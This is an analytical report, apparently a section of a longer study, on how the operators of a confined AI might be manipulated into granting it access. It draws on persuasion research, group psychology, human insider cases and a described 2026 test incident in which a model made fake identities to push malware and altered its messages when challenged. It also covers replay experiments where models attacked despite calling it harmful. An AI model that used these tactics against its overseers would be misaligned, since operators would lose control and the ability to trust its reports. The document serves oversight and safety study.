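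The system's knowledge of its operators may matter less than people tend to fear. Simon points out that in the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographic background made them only slightly more persuasive, while including more facts made them much more so. This is only mild reassurance, because a year of daily conversation would give the system a much more intimate picture of someone than those models got from a short questionnaire.

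### An action with a price

Most of the experiments measure opinions, but a confined AI gains reach only if an operator acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions such as signing petitions and giving money. The AI had sizable effects on behaviour, but these were uncorrelated with its effects on attitudes, so how much a conversation changed people's opinions did not predict how much it changed their actions.

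This makes it hard to conclude anything about the five from opinion scores, since an operator might plug in the cable for an hour without changing any opinion.

The fading of the effects offers less protection than it seems to. For the people who gave money to Save the Children, the effect had apparently worn off by the time they received a second pound, but the charity still had the first. Similarly, an operator whose judgment recovered after a month could remove a permission, but couldn't undo what the system had already done with it.

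The experiments differ most from the real situation in how much the person acting stands to lose. The participants gave up pennies, or at most a few dollars, and some of them probably liked giving to charity anyway, which is the objection Narayanan and Kapoor raised against earlier tests. An operator who released the system would risk far more, which should make the five much less likely to agree to a plain request to be let out.

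For small requests, it might not protect them at all. In DeepMind's policy test, the model got more people to sign a petition, which was free, but had no significant effect on whether they gave away their bonus. It did get people to commit money in the investment test, where they expected a profit. The five would probably see granting one more permission the same way.

### A system free to deceive

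Researchers usually limit how far an AI can lie to their participants. The confined system has whatever limits its training gave it, and its five operators don't know what those are.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, removed most of this limit. They had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and allowed the models to lie. The models were about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against it. When the researchers instructed a model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting the conspiracy.

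Freedom to deceive therefore helps the system most when its honest case for more access is weak. Lying could make up for much of that weakness, and the participants in Hackenburg's experiments could barely tell when they were being lied to. This increases the danger, though some kinds of lie would not work on the five. The Reddit accounts could pretend to be trauma counsellors because nobody knew who was writing, but the five know they are talking to the system. They are more exposed to false statements about the work itself, particularly work that none of them could have done.

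Knowledge of the subject gives some protection. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. The five know their system better than anyone else does, but they may still be unable to check its results.

Costello and his colleagues also found that a later correction reversed the effect of the false case. That correction came from researchers who knew what the AI had been doing, and the five have nobody with that knowledge to correct them.

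## Whether shared ideology and isolation protect operators or expose them

A shared ideology could raise or lower the 10% chance of giving in that the calculations about release rules assumed for each operator.

Suppose the five believe that a catastrophe is coming, that governments are too slow to prevent it, and that an AI of their own could. They also believe that nobody should trust an AI whose goals they can't check. On one view, these shared beliefs protect them from manipulation. They have given up careers for the beliefs and repeat them to one another every day, so an appeal for the system's freedom would sound like heresy. If one member were tempted to release it, the other four would be there as friends to talk them out of it.

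On the other view, the operators' commitment exposes them to manipulation. The system can leave their beliefs alone and change only what the five operators think those beliefs require. If the catastrophe seems near and the work is behind schedule, someone who cares about the cause above everything else has more reason than a bored employee to grant a permission.

Both views may be right about different requests. But if commitment generally protected operators, an AI should have little effect on people with strong beliefs, and close groups should be good at catching their members' mistakes. Researchers have tested both predictions.

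### Arguing against a strong belief

Psychologists long thought that evidence couldn't persuade conspiracy theorists. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers describe a theory in their own words and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in a three-round conversation that averaged 8.4 minutes. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. A control group discussed a neutral topic with it.

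In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. In both studies the believers lost about a fifth of their original belief. In the first, 27% of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later the effect had not measurably shrunk, unlike most of the effects in the experiments on political opinions.

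The effect was smaller among committed believers. Among people who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points, between a third and a half of the average effect, though that estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.3 to 11.4. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues put the typical drop among people who called their theory "extremely important" at 9.7 points. People who trusted AI more also changed their minds more, which matters for operators who distrust their system's goals but rely on its competence.

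In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the paper, attached an expression of concern to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the authors applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error put extra rows into the public data. The authors reported that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, significance and substantive size, and *Science* was evaluating those results when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The exact figures may change a little, but the main finding seems likely to hold.

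Follow-up work also supports the finding that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, the effect survived most of the changes the researchers made to the conversation. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that the effect extends to theories with deep religious and ethnic roots. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which the effect was the same whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. This seems at odds with Tomaino's finding that people argue back less against a machine, though his participants were discussing matters such as when to exercise.

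It is harder for the AI to change beliefs when there are few facts to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of conversation within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points each time, roughly half the earlier effect. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions that made people reflect.

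The later effects were mixed. Two months on, people who had the Trump conversations were less likely than the control groups to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. After the Kirk conversations, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

All this suggests that an AI can persuade strong believers, though it moves the most committed people less and does worse when it has little evidence to offer. The five operators work on a system nobody else has built, so outside evidence about it is scarce and most of the available evidence comes from the system itself.

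The participants also faced the AI alone and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A member of the five might lose their friends and their life's work by doing so, which should make them harder to persuade about anything the group considers settled.

### Arguing with the grain of a belief

In the conspiracy experiments, the AI told people they were wrong. An AI trying to extend its reach would not have to tell the five operators they were wrong if it could present the extra reach as a way to serve their cause.

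Experiments in which Costello and colleagues let models lie for or against a conspiracy theory give a hint of how shared ideology might affect operators' view of an AI. Participants rated the AI that argued for the theory 0.83 and the one that argued against it 0.41, on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). The researchers suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the AI arguing for the theory affirmed their judgement while the other challenged it.

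Arguing for the theory and arguing against it were about equally effective on average, but arguing against it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The AI that agreed with people's suspicions mostly produced small changes, persuading many of them that there might be some truth in the theory. A small change would be enough for a confined AI to get one more permission from an operator who already half believes that the work needs a network connection.

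This is only indirect evidence for the second view. The participants were uncertain, whereas the five are convinced, and nobody asked the participants to act on what they had come to believe.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced groupthink, the best-known theory of how close groups go wrong, in 1971. He used the term for a desire for agreement so strong that it stops members from examining a plan critically. His examples included the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. After studying the Watergate cover-up, he added a shared ideology and stress from outside threats to the conditions that produce groupthink. He thought the core of the cover-up was a group of five, made up of President Nixon and four of his aides.

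Janis's theory of groupthink would put the five operators at serious risk, but *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the research and found much less support for the theory than its fame suggests. Janis considered closeness the most important condition for groupthink, yet in several laboratory experiments close groups self-censored less than other groups, presumably because people find it easier to contradict a friend than a stranger. Less reassuringly, the close groups were also more confident in their decisions and saw them as less risky.

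*Group cohesiveness and quality of decision-making* (Mullen et al., 1994) combined the results of existing tests and found no significant overall effect of closeness on decision quality. Closeness did harm decisions when the group also had a directive leader. It did more harm when it came from members liking one another than when it came from commitment to the task or pride in the group.

| Condition | Evidence that it leads to bad decisions | The five operators |
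|---|---|---|
| Closeness | None overall, but some when it rests on personal liking | They are friends as well as believers |
| A leader who pushes a solution | Fairly consistent in experiments | They have no leader |
| Insulation from outsiders | Among the best predictors in one analysis of historical cases, mixed in the only experiment | Extreme |
| Similar members | Among the best predictors in the same analysis | Extreme |
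| No methodical procedure for deciding | Some support in experiments | They have no procedure at all |

The last three rows are the worrying ones, though the evidence behind them is thin. Clark McCauley's analysis of historical cases covered eight decisions, and he knew how each had turned out. In the one experiment on insulation that Esser describes, insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which the five can't do because they have no outside experts.

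They don't have a leader either, but the system may come to act like one. On many technical questions it will know more than any of them and be the first to propose an answer. In one experiment Esser reviews, groups whose leader announced a preferred solution early tended to go along with it, even though the members privately agreed with it less. The five could reduce this risk by writing down their own views before asking for the system's.

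Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, is much harsher about the theory. He describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of its predictions. Two came out as Janis expected, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Aldag thinks that the theory survives because it makes a good story and that people apply it to almost any decision that turned out badly. He grants that Janis's practical advice may help groups facing very stressful decisions.

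Research on groupthink therefore gives some reason to worry about the five operators' similarity and isolation, but no good reason to think they will decide badly because they are close. It gives a better reason to want a set procedure for making decisions. Esser's review includes the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. That jury met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, which the researchers who studied it mostly credited to its methodical way of reaching a decision.

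### What happens when the five talk it over

Group polarization has stronger support. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes it as the tendency of groups to move towards a more extreme version of their members' existing views after discussion. People who lean towards gun control, for example, favour it more strongly after talking to one another. Groups can also become more risk-seeking or more cautious, depending on which way they already leaned.

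Sunstein gives two main reasons. People adjust what they say, and sometimes what they think, to the people around them. And members of a group who already agree mostly hear arguments for their side, so each learns new reasons for the view they already had and few against it.

The social pressure can be strong. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. They made mistakes less than 1% of the time on their own, but 36.8% of the time when the rest of the group, who were working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. Judging whether a request for more access is safe is far harder than matching lines, so the fifth operator to hear about it may find it even harder to disagree with the other four.

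A more recent British experiment, reported by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, tested the effect of like-minded company directly by having strangers discuss politics over Zoom for half an hour. According to de Kleer's summary in *Echo Chambers Polarize*, people in groups that shared a party became more polarised than people in mixed groups. If half an hour with strangers has a noticeable effect, years of dinners with friends may have a large one, though much of that effect has probably already occurred.

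Whether polarization protects the five depends on which way most of them lean at the start. If four are inclined to refuse a request, an evening's discussion will probably harden the refusal, but if most are inclined to grant it, the same discussion will make them more eager. The system doesn't need to persuade the whole group, because once most members lean its way, they will do much of the remaining persuasion themselves.

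The system can also influence which arguments the operators hear. A closed group has few sources of new ideas, and this one has added the system, a fluent source that its members consult all day. Sunstein notes that the political scientist James Fishkin ran discussion groups that did not systematically polarise, and attributes this to the written material they received, which included claims from different sides. The five could prepare such material themselves. If they asked the system to write it, they would be relying on the system to argue against its own request.

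### When a prediction fails

Many people believe that closed groups hold their beliefs more tightly when events prove them wrong. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group in the Chicago area whose leader, Dorothy Martin, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers the day before. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the aliens came, the followers became more convinced and began to seek converts.

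*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on newly unsealed archives and concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. Afterwards, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its proselytizing stopped. Kelly also lists several later studies of apocalyptic groups, and in most of them the failed prediction weakened members' conviction or their recruiting.

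Some scholars of religion still think that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than vanished ones. He examined five examples of survival from an influential review and found that two groups had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many members, and the fate of another could not be verified.

The five's distrust of the system is also a kind of prediction that it might do something terrible if they let it, and month after month it has not done so. If closed groups clung to beliefs that events appeared to refute, the five would go on guarding the system for decades. If such groups usually give up those beliefs, as Kelly argues, a few quiet years may wear away the five's caution. Those years would prove little, since a system may behave well because it is being watched. Unlike Martin's followers, who had a date on which to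 admit they were wrong, the five have no date on which they could learn that they were right to worry.

Kelly's argument is more reassuring when applied to the system's promises. If the system told the five operators that one more permission would bring a breakthrough by spring, and no breakthrough came, they might well stop believing it. Their disbelief would help only if the permission had done no lasting damage.

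Martin's followers also show how far people will act on a belief before it fails. One of them, the physician Charles Laughead, lost his job at a university health centre for trying to convert student patients. On the night of the expected rescue, Martin sent the group out into her garden several times to meet flying saucers that never arrived, and some of her followers kept waiting. Mercier's idea that reflective beliefs rarely affect behaviour doesn't fit these people well. They gave up the belief fairly soon, but an operator could do the full harm by acting on a mistaken belief for a single night.

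In Kelly's account, the researchers got into the group by posing as believers, and they made up psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. The followers mostly refused interviews with hostile reporters, but they did not resist the researchers in the same way. The researchers spoke the group's own language, and its members took them for allies.

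This case is the closest match here to the second view, because a closed group was wary of people who mocked its beliefs but readily accepted people who appeared to share them. It is only one case, however, and Kelly's interest is in scientific misconduct rather than security.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, combined strong ideology with technical ambition on a scale few closed groups have matched. The most detailed study of how it worked is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the multi-year project behind it.

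Danzig and his colleagues found that once Aum Shinrikyo's top leaders had turned to violence, they easily got other senior members to follow, and persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. The strict hierarchy made ambitious projects easy to start and fund, but it also distorted the leaders' understanding of how well those projects were going. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the group.

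Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, reinterpreted a Buddhist idea about guiding the souls of the dead so that killing someone could count as helping them. His followers could then kill for their religion without giving up their most important belief, that they were saving people, even though its practical meaning had been reversed. On the second view, this is how committed people are likely to go wrong.

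The comparison is limited because Aum had thousands of members, a leader with final authority, and the power to punish doubters with death, while the five are friends with no leader. Aum is also famous because it turned to mass murder, and researchers have paid much less attention to the many closed groups that never hurt anyone, so its case can't show how often ideology leads to disaster. It does show that intelligent, technically trained people can keep their beliefs and still come to accept something that would have horrified them when they joined.

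### Attachment to the system

If the five operators become fond of the system, their shared ideology may protect them from it less. Isolation makes this fondness more likely, since they have few people outside the team to talk to.

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use with 981 people. They assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more emotionally and to socialise less. But the researchers did not control how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence, so the five can't assume they are safe because they talk mostly about work.

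The other evidence comes from companies' own figures and individual cases, which can show that something happens but not what causes it or how often it would happen to operators.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. The protesters' attachment to GPT-4o led a company to reverse a decision about it, though wanting to keep talking to a model is different from wanting to set it free.

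OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The chance that at least one of five ordinary users would show signs of such attachment in a given week is under 1%. The five operators, however, use the system much more than most people do and are far more intensely interested in what it is.

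The reports of delusions are more alarming. *The New York Times* described a Canadian man with no history of mental illness who spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He began to recover when he asked a different company's chatbot, which told him the idea was very unlikely to be true. He had apparently tried hard to check, but he had been asking the same chatbot that misled him. The five would have the same difficulty if they asked one another for a second opinion.

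An operator can also come to believe that the system deserves better treatment. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google whose job included testing the language model LaMDA, decided it was sentient. He said his religious beliefs led him to this view. He argued for LaMDA's interests inside the company, put it in touch with a lawyer and took his case to the press. Google rejected his conclusion, placed him on leave and later dismissed him.

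LaMDA was far weaker than current systems, and there is no good reason to think it was trying to manipulate anyone. Its history matters here because Lemoine became its advocate without giving up any of his beliefs. He applied his existing ideas about souls and persons to something new. His advocacy changed nothing for LaMDA, since his colleagues disagreed with him and he had no authority to release it himself. If one of the five were won over in the same way, that person would have the administrator password.

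### Requests that commitment resists and requests that it invites

The evidence suggests that the five operators' beliefs will protect them from some requests and make others harder to refuse. The table's entry for each kind of request is a judgement, because nobody has tested any of them on the operators of a confined AI.

| Kind of request | How it fits the group's beliefs | Probable effect of commitment |
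|---|---|---|
| To free the system for its own sake | Contradicts their distrust of it | Strong resistance, unless they become attached to it |
| To abandon or weaken the cause | Contradicts their central belief | Strong resistance, though not immunity |
| To grant a permission that the work seems to need | Serves the cause | Little resistance, and perhaps enthusiasm |
| To loosen a restriction because the cause is in danger | Serves the cause and fits their fears | Less resistance still, because refusing may look disloyal |
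| To let an outsider examine the system | Conflicts with secrecy and loyalty | Strong resistance, which leaves them less safe |

The evidence is best for the second row, where the conspiracy experiments show that an AI's arguments have less effect on committed people but still have some. The third and fourth rows depend more on inference from people's warmth towards an AI that affirmed their suspicions, the researchers who steered Martin's followers, and Aum. I would be more confident in these two rows if an experiment had asked committed people to do something that their own cause appeared to require.

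The risk of release can differ greatly with the kind of request. Suppose commitment cuts each operator's chance of giving in to a plea for freedom from 10% to 3.5%, in line with the smaller effect on the most committed conspiracy believers. If any of the five operators can act alone and they judge independently, the risk of release is 16%. Now suppose commitment instead doubles the chance to 20% when a request seems to serve the cause. That doubling is purely an assumption, but it would raise the risk that somebody grants the request to 67%. Requiring two operators to approve would lower the risk to 26% if they judge independently, but their shared judgement could make the second approval less protective.

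The five operators are likely to prepare for the wrong request. They will rehearse their answer to an AI that begs for its freedom, because their ideology has taught them to expect that. They could prepare for other requests by agreeing, before the AI asks for anything, on a list of permissions they will refuse to grant, however badly their cause seems to need them.

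## Records of human keepers and small teams that were manipulated

The persuasion experiments lasted from minutes to weeks, with very little at stake. In some real cases, manipulation went on for years, and people lost their jobs, their freedom or their trust in their closest friends because of it. Most of these people could give a manipulator something valuable without asking anyone else, as each of the five operators can, though none of them guarded an AI.

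### The escape from Clinton prison

Richard Matt and David Sweat, two convicted murderers, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in northern New York on the night of 5 June 2015 with help from two members of staff. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, brought in tools. Gene Palmer, a veteran corrections officer, passed on a package from her without checking it. He had also done Matt small favours in return for paintings and information about other prisoners.

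Mitchell and Palmer had no power to release the men, but they could carry things past the prison's checks, and that was enough for the escape. Mitchell had become close to the two prisoners over more than a year. In 2014 the prison looked into a complaint about her and Sweat and moved him to other work, but it found too little evidence to act against her and left her supervising Matt. She agreed to drive the men away after the escape, then lost her nerve and stayed at home, but by then they had already used the tools to cut a way out.

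Catherine Leahy Scott, New York's Inspector General, investigated the escape for a year. Her 150-page report, described in WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016), drew on long interviews with Sweat, Mitchell, Palmer and other staff. She blamed Mitchell's criminal conduct and Palmer's recklessness, but also "chronic complacency and systemic failures", a phrase that the television station WTSP quoted. Her main findings, which the Associated Press listed in WHDH's *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout*, were that staff had long failed to search employees' bags, count prisoners properly at night, search cells thoroughly or supervise civilian workers.

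Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell preparing the escape, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break*. If each night's count had an independent 1-in-20 chance of revealing his absence, the chance of catching him at least once would have been almost 99%. Nobody caught him, so either the counts were almost useless or they all failed for the same reason. An officer found both cells empty just after five in the morning on 6 June, according to Global News' *How two convicted killers escaped from a New York prison*.

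Lax procedure only partly explains the escape. New York's governor said at the time that nobody had escaped from the maximum-security part of the prison since it was built in the 19th century. If the lapses were as old as Leahy Scott found, careless guarding had gone on for years without an escape, until two determined prisoners and two compromised members of staff exploited it. A proper bag search would probably have stopped Mitchell, however fond she was of the men, but an ordinary employee whose bag went unsearched would not have smuggled anything in for them.

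On paper, Clinton also had most of the safeguards the five operators lack: rules for searches and counts, layers of supervisors, and an outside inspector who could investigate. But the inspector came only after the escape, and staff had let the rules lapse long before it. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that Leahy Scott was still finding lapses three years after the escape. The five operators could likewise adopt a two-person rule easily and quietly drop it within a year.

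### How many prison staff get too close

Official figures on sexual misconduct give a rough idea of how often keepers give in to prisoners, because they count any sexual relationship between staff and a prisoner, however willing both seem. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, American prison and jail authorities confirmed 902 allegations of sexual victimisation in 2011. About 430 of these (48%) involved staff. Most staff who committed sexual misconduct lost their jobs.

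Well over half a million people worked in those prisons and jails, so the confirmed cases come to fewer than one employee in 1,000 a year. At one in 1,000, a team of five keepers would have a 0.5% chance that at least one committed such misconduct within a year. If the true rate were ten times the confirmed one, the chance would be about 5%. The 10% chance per operator in the calculations about release rules looks high compared with these rates for ordinary prison staff.

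The prison figures are a poor guide, though. They miss relationships that nobody reported or could prove, and favours like Palmer's, which involved no sex, so they probably understate how often prisoners gain influence over staff. But they also include staff who abused their power over prisoners, which is close to the opposite of a prisoner manipulating a guard. The workforce includes many people who rarely speak to prisoners, and few employees spend every working day for a year talking with the same prisoner, much as all five operators do with the AI.

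The figures also count compromised employees, not escapes. Most improper relationships end in a dismissal without an escape, because a compromised employee must still get something past the gate, the headcounts and the other staff, whereas a compromised AI operator only has to change a setting.

### The maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free data compression programs that many versions of the Linux operating system rely on. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. A maintainer decides which proposed changes go into a project, so Collin could effectively put code onto a large share of the world's servers.

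In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The following year, other little-known accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and pressed Collin to bring in someone else. He answered that his capacity was limited, partly for health reasons, and that the work was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan was the obvious choice because he was already helping, and he gradually gained the right to change the code and then to publish new versions. Many people who have studied the case suspect that the same person or group controlled the complaining accounts, but nobody has established who any of them were.

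On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden back door, which could have given whoever controlled it access to a great many machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on XZ Utils, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and warned the public on 29 March. By then the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

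The project had no independent review of what went into each release, and the only person available to do it was Collin's new colleague, the person the project most needed protection from. Either of them could publish a version alone, so adding a the colleague gave the project one more way to fail, as each added operator does when all five hold the password.

The XZ Utils case comes closer than any of the persuasion experiments to showing what happens when a request follows a long period of real help. Jia Tan contributed for more than two years before abusing his position, and most of his contributions worked. Collin had little reason to suspect him in particular, whereas the five know whom they distrust. But Collin's workload mattered at least as much as his trust, because a volunteer who can't keep up will welcome a competent person who offers to take on some of the work.

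The five may be in the same position. They have nobody else to share the work with, and their system is the most capable help they have. They could easily decide to let it summarise its own logs, or check its own requests before a tired human signs them. By accepting help with a chore, they would give the system influence over the checks on itself, without anyone having to talk them into freeing it.

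### Police officers inside activist groups

British police officers lived under false identities among political activists for four decades. The Undercover Policing Inquiry, which the government set up in 2015, has been examining about 139 of these officers, who reported on more than 1,000 groups from 1968 onwards. Many of the groups were small, held strong shared beliefs and were quite suspicious of the police.

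Deployments often lasted about four years. The officers came to meetings, did routine jobs that others avoided and, in some cases, rose to positions of responsibility. Several had long relationships with women who had no idea who they were, and at least one fathered a child. In 2015 the Metropolitan Police apologised to seven women for relationships that it called "abusive, deceitful, manipulative and wrong".

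Mark Kennedy, an undercover police officer, spent about seven years among environmental campaigners, starting in 2003. In 2010 his partner found a passport in his real name, and their friends confronted him. Courts later overturned the convictions of 20 people who had planned to occupy a power station, because prosecutors had not disclosed evidence about Kennedy's role.

Most of the activists knew that the police might be watching them, but this did little to help them identify the friend who drove them to demonstrations as a spy. The five could make the same mistake by distrusting their system in general while accepting each report it gives them.

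One group did catch an undercover officer. In the 1970s a policeman calling himself Rick Gibson became a leading figure in the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland. When he tried to join Big Flame, a small socialist group, its members grew suspicious, looked into his background and found that his identity was false. They confronted him with the evidence, and he disappeared from their circle. Big Flame had no security department, but its members caught him because they were willing to check a comrade's story against something other than his own word.

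The five could check some of the system's claims themselves. If it reported that a task had failed for lack of a software update, one of them could try to reproduce the failure on a separate machine before discussing the update. They would need someone from outside to check results that none of them understands.

The police unit behind most of the early deployments was itself a fairly closed group. It ran from 1968 to 2008, and its existence was secret. Sir John Mitting, who chairs the inquiry, concluded in a 2023 interim report on the unit's first 14 years that its results hadn't justified its methods. He thought it would have ended quickly if the public had known about it. The officers' managers were experienced and had a legal department nearby, but hardly anyone independent was in a position to object.

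The inquiry examines whole police units, including uneventful deployments, and not only disasters that became famous, which gives it a great advantage over the other cases as evidence. It suggests that a patient, well-supported impostor could usually stay inside a small political group for years. However, the officers mainly wanted information and trust, and few had to persuade anyone to hand over something the group was deliberately guarding.

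### An AI that pressed a stranger for approval

The closest case involving an AI happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff were measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so that it could see the most the models could do.

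In one run, Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, failed to solve the challenge by the intended route. It then tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. The change needed the project maintainer's approval, so the model created several false identities to press for it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When somebody challenged it in public, it altered its earlier messages to look harmless.

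The maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and examined it safely. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. The institute stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several instances and depended on people being vigilant.

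The model left a complete record of what it did, so AISI could count its unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Across 122 runs of the challenge, AISI found 19 such actions, in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure for Mythos 5. The worst behaviour came mostly from a single line of activity, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 tries to manipulate someone in a fifth of its tasks.

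AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened, so a warning sign could have gone unseen. According to the news site The Record, a smaller model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning seemed at one point to refuse to continue, producing text about not assisting with social engineering, before the summaries resumed.

Faulty instructions were partly to blame. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model had been told the intended solution was off limits, which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. AISI agrees that this contributed, but it also saw such behaviour in some runs where the model had what it needed. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026),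 "a severe form of dishonesty".

The model was apparently only trying to finish the task. It wasn't trying to escape, and AISI found that no model attacked the institute's own systems. A difficult assignment may therefore be enough to lead an AI to manipulate the people who limit its access, even if it has no desire for freedom. The five give their system difficult assignments every day.

### Replaying the moment before the attack

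Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation where it could do no harm.

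With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually recognised, when asked separately, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when left to do the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well reduced this to three samples out of 25.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked under conditions where they would say, if asked, that attacking was harmful. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

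Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. It often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that didn't support that conclusion. One such ground was a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might well have put there. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one that the models used favoured carrying on. The evidence comes largely from the models' own written reasoning, which may not accurately explain why they acted.

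The five probably question their system about its intentions and would probably find good answers reassuring. These replays suggest that such answers are weak evidence of how the system will behave. It could sincerely condemn deceiving its operators when one of them asks, then deceive them later that day during a hard task.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was.

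| Model | Scenarios in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which may reflect better training. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that the results it was getting were fabricated.

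The zero for GPT-5.5 offers limited reassurance, because when GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles. The other models more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back because it can't find a way to attack may do so once it becomes more capable, or once its operators remove the obstacle for an unrelated reason.

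### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

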